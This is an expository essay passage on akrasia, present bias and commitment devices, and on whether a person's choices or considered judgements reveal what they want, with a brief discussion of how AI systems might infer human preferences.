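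Aristotle also distinguished people who deliberate but fail to act on their conclusion from impetuous people, who act before deliberating. If Alice is impetuous, she may not yet have formed a judgement for an observer to discover when she takes the cake.

### Davidson's puzzle

Donald Davidson gave the problem its best-known modern form in 1970. By his definition, people act akratically if they do something intentionally, believe that an alternative is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. His puzzle consists of three claims that each seem true:

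1. If people want to do one thing more than another and believe they are free to do either, then they will do the one they want more, if they intentionally do either.
2. If people judge that one thing would be better to do than another, they want to do it more.
3. People sometimes act akratically.

The first two claims seem to imply that people always do what they judge better, as long as they act intentionally and believe they have the choice. That appears to rule out the third claim. An observer who infers Alice's judgement from her choices relies on something like the same two claims, one to link her choice to what she wanted and the other to link what she wanted to what she judged best.

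Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing judgements that are relative to reasons from unconditional ones. When Alice deliberates, she judges that toast is better in view of her health and that cake is better in view of the taste. She can then weigh everything together and judge that toast is better in view of all the reasons she has. This is still a judgement about what the reasons support. The encyclopedia compares it to a detective who sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it. Akratic Alice never takes the further step of concluding simply that toast is better, and only that unconditional judgement comes under the second claim.

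On this account, she is irrational but doesn't contradict herself. She is irrational because she violates Davidson's principle of continence, which is that people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. The cake's taste gives her a reason to eat it, but in her own judgment she has no adequate reason to eat it rather than toast.

Most later philosophers think Davidson's solution is too narrow. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head for an early start. A friend assumes that Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid, and that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have drawn the unconditional conclusion that abstaining is best and acted against it, which Davidson's account does not allow.

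Alfred Mele rejects the tight link between judging and wanting. He argues that the strength of a person's desire for something may not match how highly they rate it, for example because the reward is close at hand. This fits the earlier example, in which the sight of cake added 3 to its pull without making it any more enjoyable to eat. Critics of Mele's view ask how acting on such a desire differs from compulsion. The answer also matters to an observer, because a choice that Alice could not help making is no evidence of what she judged best. Mele's view explains most easily how Sam can mean what he says, but it needs some account of what makes his drinking free. Akrasia requires only that Sam's judgement and choice conflict, so it does not settle which of them deserves more trust.

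### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will means giving up a resolution when one should have kept it, and that philosophers had been describing something else. A resolution is an intention people form to resist inclinations they expect to feel later. On Monday, Alice might resolve to order toast on Tuesday because she expects the cake to tempt her. On Tuesday she tells herself one slice can't hurt, decides cake would be best, and eats it. She has broken her resolution, but she acted as she then judged best, so this is not akrasia. If she had made no resolution and had eaten the cake while thinking toast better, she would have been akratic but not weak-willed in Holton's sense.

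Someone who breaks a leg in the morning can reasonably cancel an evening run, so dropping a plan isn't always weakness of will. Holton therefore thinks that no purely descriptive test can identify weakness of will, because one also has to ask whether the person should have kept to the intention. He later softened his claim about what ordinary people mean by the phrase. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, by Holton and May, reports experiments suggesting that the everyday concept depends on a loose cluster of factors and matches neither definition exactly.

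A record of Alice's plans and meals can show that she abandoned a plan. To identify akrasia, or acting against one's own best judgment, an observer needs to know what she judged best at the moment she took the cake, which can't be determined from her plan or her meal.

### Discounting and time inconsistency

Economists call people time-inconsistent if they make a plan and later prefer to abandon it without having learned anything new. The formal theory of this behavior starts from the fact that people usually value a reward less if they have to wait for it. Economists model this by multiplying the reward's value by a number called a discount factor.

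Standard economic theory uses exponential discounting, in which a delay of $d$ days multiplies a payment's value by $\delta^d$, where $\delta$ is a number no greater than 1. If $\delta$ is 0.9, Alice values $110 tomorrow at 99, so she prefers $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further away, both values shrink by the same factor, so she still prefers the earlier one and won't change her mind just because time passes.

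Hyperbolic discounting works differently. Its simplest version uses the factor

$$D(d) = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

Alice now values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 110/2, or 55, so she takes the $100. But she values $100 in 30 days at 100/31, or about 3.23, and $110 in 31 days at 110/32, or about 3.44, so if asked today, she plans to wait for the $110. Waiting an extra day halves the value of a reward available now, but reduces the value of one 30 days away by only about 3 per cent. Nine days before the earlier payment, she values both at exactly 10, and after that she prefers the $100.

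This curve is unrealistically steep for money, so researchers usually add a constant and write $1/(1+kd)$. The AI researcher Evans uses this form and notes that any discounting other than exponential makes a person time-inconsistent. The psychologist George Ainslie thinks hyperbolic discounting causes many failures of will, and that people resist it by treating today's choice as a prediction of later ones. If Alice expects that eating cake today means eating it every day, she has much more to lose from a single slice.

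Many economists use a simpler formula, known as quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting:

$$U = u_0 + \beta\left(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots\right)$$

Here $u_0$ is what the person enjoys or suffers now, and $u_1$, $u_2$ and so on are what they will enjoy or suffer in later periods. If $\beta$ is 1, this is exponential discounting. If $\beta$ is less than 1, everything in the future loses an extra fraction of its value because it isn't immediate, which economists call present bias.

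Beshears and colleagues give an example with $\beta$ at 1/2 and $\delta$ at 1, which we can apply to a visit to the gym. The effort of the visit counts as −4, and the benefit, which comes one period later, counts as 6. When Alice thinks about the visit in advance, both are in the future, so she halves both, gets −2 + 3 = 1, and plans to go. When the time comes, she halves only the benefit, gets −4 + 3 = −1, and stays at home.

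At that moment Alice prefers to stay at home, and the formula doesn't represent any judgement that she ought to go. Beta-delta discounting therefore describes a plan that she drops, and it describes akrasia only if we add that she still judges the visit worthwhile while she stays at home. Many economists add something like this when they treat $\beta$ as an error and take the person's true interests to be those with $\beta$ at 1. Beshears and colleagues note that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences, so we need a further assumption to decide which set counts.

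### Naive and sophisticated people

A naive person doesn't foresee these reversals and expects to follow their plans. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins describes a sophisticated person, who foresees the reversals and plans by working backward. They work out what they will do in the last period, then in the period before it, and so on back to the present.

Suppose Alice must give up one of the next three weekends to file her taxes. The job takes 4 units of effort this weekend, 6 on the next and 9 on the last. Again $\beta$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 1. If she is naive, she compares an effort of 4 now with half of 6, which is 3, and puts the job off. A week later she compares 6 with half of 9, which is 4.5, and puts it off again, so she files on the last weekend, when it takes 9.

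If Alice is sophisticated, she realizes that next weekend she would put off her taxes until the last weekend. She therefore compares a burden of 4 now with a later burden of 9, which she discounts by half to 4.5, and files straight away. Someone with no present bias would do the same, so an observer who sees only the prompt tax return can't tell whether Alice is free of present bias or has planned around it.

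Sophisticated people have a reason to restrict their own future choices. In the gym example, a fine of more than 1 for staying at home would get Alice to go. Suppose, though, that she is only partly aware of her bias and thinks $\beta$ is 0.6. She then expects the visit to feel like −4 + 3.6, or −0.4, so she agrees to a fine of 0.5, thinking it will be enough. When the time comes the visit feels like −1, so she stays at home and pays the fine. She ends up worse off than a fully naive Alice, who would have seen no need for a fine, and a fully sophisticated Alice, who would have set it high enough.

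### Snacks, gyms and savings

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested for such reversals among 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. They based their predictions on the beta-delta model. In their illustration, a healthy snack is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 at both times. Setting $\beta$ to 1/2 halves all future value, so someone choosing on the spot values the healthy snack at 125 and the unhealthy one at 150, and picks the unhealthy one. Someone choosing a period ahead halves everything, gets 112.5 and 100, and so picks the healthy one.

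An experimenter offered 200 employees a free snack for the following week and asked them to choose in advance from an apple, a banana, crisps, nuts, a Mars bar and a Snickers bar. A week later the experimenter returned at the agreed time, claimed not to know what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. In advance, 99 chose fruit, but on the day only about 34 did. About 70 of the 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. According to Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, the share choosing fruit fell more among women (from 51 to 11 per cent) than among men (from 48 to 25 per cent).

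Read and van Leeuwen also varied how hungry people were. People chose a snack in advance either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and received it at one of the same two times. Among those who would get their snack when hungry, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy one in advance if they were already hungry, compared with 56 per cent if they had just eaten. People seem to project their current appetite onto the future, so even a sincere plan can misstate what they will want. But this cannot explain the main result, which also held for people who had just had lunch on both occasions and so could predict their later appetite from their current one. Among them, the share choosing unhealthy snacks rose from 26 per cent in advance to about 70 per cent when the snack arrived.

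Records from health clubs suggest that many people fail to foresee their own behaviour. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied more than 7,000 members of three American clubs. Those who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them only $10 per visit. Members might choose the monthly contract because they overestimate how often they will go, or because they know that making each further visit free will help them go. Overconfidence looks more likely, because members waited more than two months on average between their last visit and cancelling, and someone who foresaw their own behaviour should cancel sooner.

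Commitment devices let people restrict or penalise their own future behaviour. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment that randomly offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The account had a large average effect on bank savings, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems, as Alice did with her fine of 0.5.

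### New information and changing tastes

A person can change a plan without any present bias if they learn something in the meantime. Suppose Alice has an upset stomach one day in five, and on those days toast is better for her than cake by 10. On the other four days cake is better by 1. If she has to order a week ahead, toast is better by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1$, or 1.2 on average, so she orders toast. If she can choose again on the day, when she knows how her stomach feels, she will switch to cake four times out of five. She looks weak-willed when she switches, but her preferences are the same as when she ordered.

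Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that, for a broad class of preferences, new information can account for any pattern of revised choices unless the later ranking of two options is always the opposite of the earlier one. By that standard, even the snack experiment does not prove present bias, because almost 30 per cent of those who planned to eat fruit did so. Present bias still seems more plausible. New information would explain the result only if many people had planned to eat fruit on the small chance that they would have a very strong reason to want it, and few of them had that reason on the day.

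Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers can identify time inconsistency if people can put a price on their preferences. In the example above, Alice would pay up to 1.2 in advance to have toast instead of cake. On the day, she would pay 10 for toast one time in five and 1 for cake the other four times, which averages 1.2 in favour of toast. If she has no present bias and money is worth the same to her throughout, her advance price should match the average of her later prices. If her later prices for toast average less than her advance price, new information can't explain the difference.

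Tastes can also change with time. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates this from present bias by asking people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and then asking again at a later date. A hyperbolic discounter shows present bias on the first occasion, by preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Someone whose patience varies from month to month may choose consistently across delays on each occasion but switch choices from one occasion to the next. At least half of Halevy's subjects were time-consistent. Of those who weren't, about half showed no present bias in their choices across delays, which suggests that their tastes had changed.

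If Alice expects her tastes to change, she will want to keep her options open, but if she expects temptation, she may want to close some off. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, followed people's plans over several dates and found widespread reversals along with a demand for flexibility. The people who wanted flexibility were not mainly trying to protect themselves from their later choices. They could still be prone to akrasia, though, because someone who doesn't foresee temptation sees no danger in having more options.

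Complexity can also produce choices that look like present bias. Enke and co-authors gave people problems with the same mathematical structure as choices over time but no delay, such as valuing an immediate payment after it has shrunk by a fixed percentage several times. People's answers showed the same apparent anomalies, and those who made these calculation errors tended to make similar choices when the delays were real. Models that leave out complexity greatly overestimate present bias. This is a serious problem for experiments about amounts of money, and probably a smaller one for a choice between an apple and a Mars bar. A researcher can rule out time as the cause of apparent impatience if it remains when people are given the same problem without the delay.

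### The cost of resisting temptation

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain self-control without any change in preferences. In their model, people care about the menu as well as the meal, because resisting a tempting option is unpleasant. They value a menu $M$ at

$$U(M) = \max_{x \in M}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in M} v(y)$$

Here $u$ is how much the person values an option when nothing tempts them, and $v$ is how tempting the option is. When choosing from the menu, they pick the option with the highest total of $u$ and $v$. The last term subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu, so the person loses some utility whenever they choose something less tempting.

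Suppose toast has a value of 2 and no temptation, while cake has a value of 1 and a temptation of 0.5. Alice chooses toast, because its value and temptation add up to 2, while the cake's add up to 1.5. But a menu with both dishes is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 2 for a menu with toast alone. She would give up as much as 0.5 in value to have the cake removed, although she isn't going to eat it.

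If the temptation rises to 3, as in the earlier example, cake totals 4 and toast totals 2, so she takes the cake and the menu is worth 4 − 3, or 1. If she resisted, the effort would leave her with 2 − 3, or −1, so eating the cake is the best she can do from this menu. A friend could help by taking her to a café without cake, but would make her worse off by talking her into ordering toast when cake was available.

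A useful test is whether Alice will pay to remove a cake she is sure she would resist. A sophisticated beta-delta discounter gains nothing from removing an option they know they won't take, but someone for whom resisting takes effort would benefit. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) extend this kind of model to naive people by comparing how they rank menus in advance with what they later choose. If Alice ranks a menu of toast and cake above one with only cake, she must expect to choose toast. If she then takes the cake, she has misjudged her self-control.

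### When people pay to be restricted

All these tests rely on what people will pay to change their own future choices, so they can't show much about self-control if those payments are unreliable. Carrera, Royer and colleagues examined this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the only apparent reason to choose it is to push oneself to exercise. Even so, 64 per cent chose it for 8 visits, 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16.

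The researchers also offered participants contracts that paid $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Carrera and colleagues report in a later summary that about half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Hardly anyone can need protection from both too little exercise and too much. Participants may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt that the researchers expected them to say yes. The researchers found that neither confusion between the two kinds of contract nor inattention explained the result.

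Some participants learned how often they had gone to the gym in the past and that its members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them more aware of their present bias, yet they took up fewer contracts to go more often. One explanation is that people who know they might miss the threshold have more reason to fear losing the $80.

Carrera and colleagues therefore used a different measure. Suppose Alice expects to go to the gym eight times, and someone offers her a small payment for each visit. If she expects to behave just as she wants to, raising the payment by a dollar is worth about $8 to her. If she would give up $12 for the raise, the extra $4 shows how much she values the added motivation to go. By this measure, participants valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average. These valuations were unrelated to who took up the commitment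 contracts.

The researchers estimated an average $\beta$ of 0.55 from participants' forecasts, valuations and actual visits. Participants behaved as if they believed it was 0.84, so on average they were strongly present-biased and only partly aware of it. People who took up the contracts for more visits exercised more, but on average they lost the equivalent of about $8, $19 and $11 for the three thresholds, largely because many fell short and forfeited the money. These results support the existence of present bias but show that willingness to sign a commitment contract is poor evidence of it. A researcher who offers such a contract should also offer its opposite, to see how many people accept both.

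### What Alice judges at the counter

Ordinary records of behaviour allow few of these checks. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that time inconsistency is very hard to test for using only the choices a person actually makes along the way. Those choices don't show the plans the person would have made, the menus they would have avoided or the prices they would have paid.

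An observer could rule out false beliefs, new information and mistakes about complex options, see Alice regularly pay to keep cake off next week's menu, and still not know whether she is akratic. She might change her mind each time she reaches the counter and sincerely judge that cake is best today. Or she might be akratic and eat the cake while still judging that toast is better. Her plans, payments and meals could be the same in both cases.

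The obvious test is to ask her as she picks up the fork. If she says "I've decided cake is better today", she has probably dropped her plan. If she says "Toast would be better, but I'm having this" and means it, she is akratic. She may instead be repeating the conventional view of healthy eating without holding it herself, as Hare suspected, so it would be best to ask when her friends can't hear. Her payments to avoid cake next week make her more believable, since people don't usually pay to impress others when nobody is watching. But the payments show what she wants for next week, and the observer still has little evidence except her word of what she thinks about the slice on her plate.

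## When words and choices conflict, which shows what the person wants?

Suppose Alice is alone and about to eat cake. She says sincerely that toast would be better, then eats the cake. An observer who knows all this still has to decide which to bring her tomorrow. Watching more meals won't help, because behaviour alone provably can't show which of someone's choices are mistakes. The observer needs some reason to trust her judgement over her choices, or the reverse.

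### The case for choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose model explains why Alice might pay to keep cake off the menu, made the strictest case for relying on choices in a 2005 essay, "The Case for Mindless Economics". They argued that economists and psychologists ask different questions, even when they use the same words. An economist who says that a change would improve Alice's welfare means only that she would make the change if she could, not that it would make her happy or that she would approve of it on reflection. A brain scan showing that she gets no pleasure from cake therefore couldn't refute the economist's claim.

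Gul and Pesendorfer think economists should study how markets and other institutions work given what people want, and should not act as therapists who improve what people want. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out that they did allow that research in psychology could be useful to economists. But they accept only choices as evidence. If Alice pays on Monday to keep cake off Tuesday's menu, an economist can learn from that choice that cake tempts her, without asking how she feels. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post at Econlib (2006), agreed that results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two are about different things, but he thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

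This definition makes the economist impossible to refute, but it doesn't help the observer much. If "cake improves Alice's welfare" just means "Alice would choose cake", the claim gives nobody a reason to bring her cake. The observer wanted to know whether to act on her choice, and calling the choice "welfare" doesn't answer that.

Amartya Sen objected that people often choose for reasons other than getting what they would most like. In one of his examples, a dinner guest who would enjoy an apple takes one if the basket holds two, but if it holds only one, she leaves it for somebody else out of politeness. Her choices break a basic rule of consistency, because whether she picks an apple over nothing depends on whether there is a second apple. A defender of revealed preference can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but knowing that this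 difference matters to the guest requires knowing something about her reasons.

Daniel Hausman objects that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with what the person believes. Romeo could have lived with Juliet, but he kills himself because he thinks she is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. An economist who infers preferences from choices has therefore already assumed something about the person's mind. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, and that part of its content can't be captured by any general procedure for observing choices.

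### A gun to the head

In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) makes a bolder claim than Gul and Pesendorfer, that choices show what people want even when nearly everyone else sees illness. The title refers to Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain behaviour by what people want and what they are able to do, and they call limits on the latter constraints. Flu is mainly a constraint, because a person with flu can't walk as fast or as far. Caplan argues that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over things such as a career or a stable family, and that drinkers aren't irrational just because most people would choose differently.

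To tell the two apart, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a threat or a reward changes what someone does, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man won't make him walk, but pointing one at an alcoholic will probably stop him drinking. Much weaker incentives often work too. He cites research in which a high percentage of heavy drinkers and drug users quit for a moderate payment.

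Many drinkers say they want to stop. Caplan replies that expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame and punishment, so he treats their words as a kind of misreporting. He later softened this view in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, where he compares drinkers to people who say "I can't come to your party" when they mean they don't want to. They are repeating a convenient phrase without checking whether it is true, which isn't exactly lying.

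In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a man who gets sober, goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, and then drinks heavily after one very bad day. He is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself, and when he recovers he goes back to the meetings. The explanation that he really prefers drinking and only pretends to regret it doesn't seem to fit, because he would be going to extraordinary lengths to excuse a single night. Caplan answers that people often feel inner conflict and remorse without being ill. He may be right about illness, but he concedes that the man's regret can be sincere, and if it is, an observer still has to decide whether his words or his drinking show what he wants.

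Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, attacks Caplan's test itself. People with migraines lie in dark rooms but would go to a loud party at gunpoint, so by Caplan's test a migraine is a preference for dark rooms. If Caplan answers that a migraine also causes pain, which no threat can stop, a psychiatrist can say the same about the sadness in depression. Caplan, in *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, denies that he is ignoring what goes on in people's minds. He says he is claiming that strange preferences usually explain strange behaviour better than illness does.

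Alexander instead divides preferences into goals, which people want to have, and urges, which they would rather be without. People act on whichever is stronger. In his example, a man's goal of staying sober for his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200. Medication takes 20 off the urge and Alcoholics Anonymous adds 20 to the goal, but he still drinks. Therapy, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 deposit that he loses if he drinks, and a book about self-control together add another 70 to the goal. He stops drinking, because the goal is now at 190 and the urge at 180. Then a friend dies, which adds 20 to the urge, and he gives up the meetings, which takes 20 off the goal, so he starts drinking again.

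Threatening this man with a gun would add thousands to the value of staying sober, so it would work on him as surely as on someone who drinks without regret. Caplan's evidence about payments also fits both kinds of drinker. Akrasia, as Davidson defined it, requires people to believe that they could do otherwise, so an akratic drinker should usually respond to the threat. The test can show that someone was able to stop drinking, but not whether he was doing what he judged best when he drank.

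The two also disagree about whether "able" has a sharp meaning. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines a runner who normally gives up after 5 km. Under threat of death he manages 6, then 7, then 7.1, and collapses before 7.2. On Caplan's account, he preferred not to run the first 7.1 km and was unable to run the rest, although the difficulty was of the same kind throughout. Caplan insists that the two categories cover every case, because anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to. Both can be right, since there may be an exact point at which the runner can't go on, but the growing effort before that point still affects how much we can infer from his stopping about what he wants.

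Caplan also argues that if people were really divided against themselves, stickK.com, a website where people make commitment contracts, would be a technology giant. This is weak evidence, because the gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues found that signing such contracts is a poor sign of present bias.

### The case for considered judgement

Alexander sides with goals, which gives authority to the preferences a person endorses. The economist John Harsanyi drew a related distinction in a 1977 essay, between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences show in their behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

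People draw this distinction for themselves. If Alice learns that the cake contains nuts, to which she is allergic, she will say that she never wanted a cake with nuts in it, not that her taste has changed. On Harsanyi's view, the same reasoning applies to temptation. Her judgement on a calm Sunday counts for more than her choice at the counter because she makes it under better conditions. But her choice is better evidence than her words if she says "toast" carelessly and then chooses cake after long thought.

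Harsanyi also thought that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count when we work out what is good for society. Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". It is easy to confuse this with correcting a person's mistakes. Suppose Ben wants Alice to fail, and would still want it if he knew everything and thought carefully. This is one of his true preferences. There may be good reasons to disregard it, but an observer who leaves it out is no longer describing what Ben wants.

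In 1971, Harry Frankfurt gave a different account of what it means to endorse a desire. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, which Frankfurt called a second-order desire because it is about another desire. The addict cares which of his desires moves him to act, and when he takes the drug, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who has the same craving but doesn't care whether he acts on it. The two could behave identically, but an observer has far more reason to help the unwilling addict stop.

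Gary Watson asked why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. The addict might also wish he cared less about quitting, and then we would need a third desire to settle the matter, and so on. Frankfurt later said that the series ends when someone identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. This describes what it is like to have made up one's mind, but people can do that wholeheartedly for bad reasons.

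Caplan bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill that removed their same-sex attraction, and asks whether that shows they are sick. Alexander accepts that his theory has awkward implications here, since gay people in a traditional religious community may have strong urges they don't endorse. The same disapproval that makes people misreport what they want can also make them wish they wanted something else. When that happens, asking them in private won't help, because they sincerely endorse the goal their community has taught them.

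Full-information accounts are meant to deal with this by appealing to what a person would want if they knew much more. Peter Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, while clear liquids would help. A Lonnie who understood his condition would want the actual Lonnie to have clear liquids. Neither Lonnie's words nor his order shows this. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want *for* the actual one because the two may need different things. For instance, a book about dehydration would be useful only to the actual Lonnie.

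The idea works well for drinks and less well for whole lives. To compare two lives fairly, the informed person would apparently have to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could do this. Part of what it is like to grow up in a secluded community is not knowing any other way to live, and someone with vivid knowledge of every alternative can no longer experience that. The order in which the informed person learned about the lives might also affect which one they preferred. And they might find the actual person's life so limited that they no longer cared about it in the right way.

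A more practical problem is that observers never meet the fully informed Alice, so they have to guess what she would say. Someone who thinks health matters more than pleasure will probably guess toast. Alice's considered judgement is a better guide to what she wants than her choice when that choice depends on a mistake she would recognise, such as a false belief about the ingredients. It is less reliable when the observer has to imagine what a much wiser Alice would say.

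### When the choice is better than the judgement

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim escape means stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

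Huck is akratic because he acts against his own judgement, but that judgement is terrible and he does the right thing. Nomy Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia. Jonathan Bennett had earlier described the scene as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Arpaly goes further and gives Huck credit for responding to a good reason. During their time on the raft, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, although he would never offer it as a reason.

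In another, more everyday example of Arpaly's, Emily has always believed that she should get a PhD in chemistry. Once she starts, she feels restless and unmotivated, and eventually she leaves. She thinks she is being irrational, but she has been responding all along to good evidence that the programme doesn't suit her, without ever drawing that conclusion. A friend who held Emily to her considered judgement and talked her into staying would harm her.

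If Arpaly is right, a conflict between judgement and choice doesn't show which of the two to trust, so an observer would have to look at what the choice responds to. If Emily's restlessness disappears whenever she works on something other than chemistry, it is probably a reaction to chemistry itself. Her judgement deserves more weight if she is restless in every job that requires effort. If Alice eats cake mainly at her friends' birthdays, rather than whenever she sees one, she may care more about joining in than her remarks about healthy food suggest.

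Defenders of considered judgement have a good reply to the story about Huck. If he knew more and thought more clearly, he would give up the principle that required him to report Jim. His case therefore counts only against the judgement he actually makes, not the one he would make under better conditions. But this reply makes the theory harder to use, because the observer can no longer assume that what someone sincerely says is close to what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

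Huck's case also differs from Alice's because readers can judge his act by a standard that doesn't depend on what he wants. They know he acted well because they know slavery is wrong. That his act was morally better doesn't prove he wanted it more. There is no such standard for choosing between cake and toast, so an observer who decides that Alice's choice is wiser than her judgement may just be relying on their own taste for cake.

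### Preferences made on the spot

Everyone in the dispute so far has assumed that Alice has a preference to find. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that made many psychologists doubt this. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Suppose Alice is offered a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $50. She takes the first when she has to pick one, but when she has to put a price on each, she says $8 for the first and $12 for the second.

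These answers can't all express one ranking. If the first bet is worth the same to her as $8, the second is worth the same as $12, and she prefers the first bet to the second, then she ought to prefer $8 to $12. Economists call this a preference reversal. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that such reversals didn't matter for economics, but found them again in experiments with real money. One explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people construct a preference when asked for one, and the form of the question affects the result.

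Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, used a similar idea against Harsanyi's kind of theory. They argued in 2016 that economists who try to remove mistakes from people's choices picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Someone might take cake when the cafeteria displays the cake first, and fruit when it displays the fruit first. Even with all the facts and perfect powers of reasoning, he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first. Logic doesn't determine how much he should feel like eating cake, so there is no error for him to correct by reasoning, and no single choice that perfect reasoning would lead him to make.

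Hausman answered that economists can talk about an underlying preference without believing in an inner agent. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) quotes him describing such a preference as an account of what matters most to an actual person, who can "affirm or dispute" that account. This seems a good answer when the person affirms one account, but Sugden's point stands if the man in the cafeteria says he likes both.

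In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply these doubts to AI systems that learn a reward function from human behaviour. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference leaves most of these out. A machine that knows only that Alice prefers toast can't tell whether she cares about her heart, her weight or the suffering of hens. If she can't weigh health against pleasure, giving each dish a single score also implies a comparison she can't make. And if her preferences change or differ between situations, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to act on them.

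They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. The system could then rely on the standards when Alice's preferences don't settle what it should do. For example, a good waiter brings what the customer orders, whatever he suspects about her deeper values, while a good dietitian would take those values into account. But a good assistant still has to infer what Alice wants, and the people who write the standards will have to decide how far it should trust her words when she keeps doing something else.

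### How much of this is noise?

Preference reversals, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, are weaker evidence against stable preferences than they seem. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that people make errors in both choosing and pricing, and that the amount of error may differ between the two. Suppose a hundred people all prefer the safer of two bets. Choosing is easy, so 80 of them pick it, but pricing is harder, so only 55 give it the higher price. That difference of 25 looks like a reversal even though all hundred people preferred the safer bet throughout.

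If preferences are stable and errors follow the simplest assumptions, each person should favour the same bet more than half the time whether choosing or pricing, though the two percentages can differ. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of percentages could arise in a group of such people, and compared them with 323 earlier experiments and 424 more from two recent papers. In about 70 to 80 per cent of the experiments, people favoured the safer bet more often when choosing than when pricing, which is the usual finding. Yet 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

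This test is easy to pass, because even under the strictest assumptions, stable preferences could produce half of all possible combinations of percentages. The more recent experiments allowed a stronger test, because the same people had both made choices and given prices. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these data into 84 groupings, assumed that tastes and errors both follow bell curves, and rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of the groupings. So noise can explain most of the reversals in the older kind of data, but apparently not all the instability in people's answers.

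Unexpectedly, people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groupings and more cautious when pricing in the other half. The direction depended partly on the kind of bet. This counts against the idea that choosing reliably makes people cautious. It gives some support to the broader idea that the form of the question affects the answer, although the result could instead reflect a failure of the bell-curve assumption.

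### Showing people their own conflicts

We can show Alice the conflict and let her decide which of her preferences has authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University. They first showed each participant some general rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule, which Sen's polite guest breaks, was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to determine their choice or would rather choose for themselves, and their answer could affect their pay.

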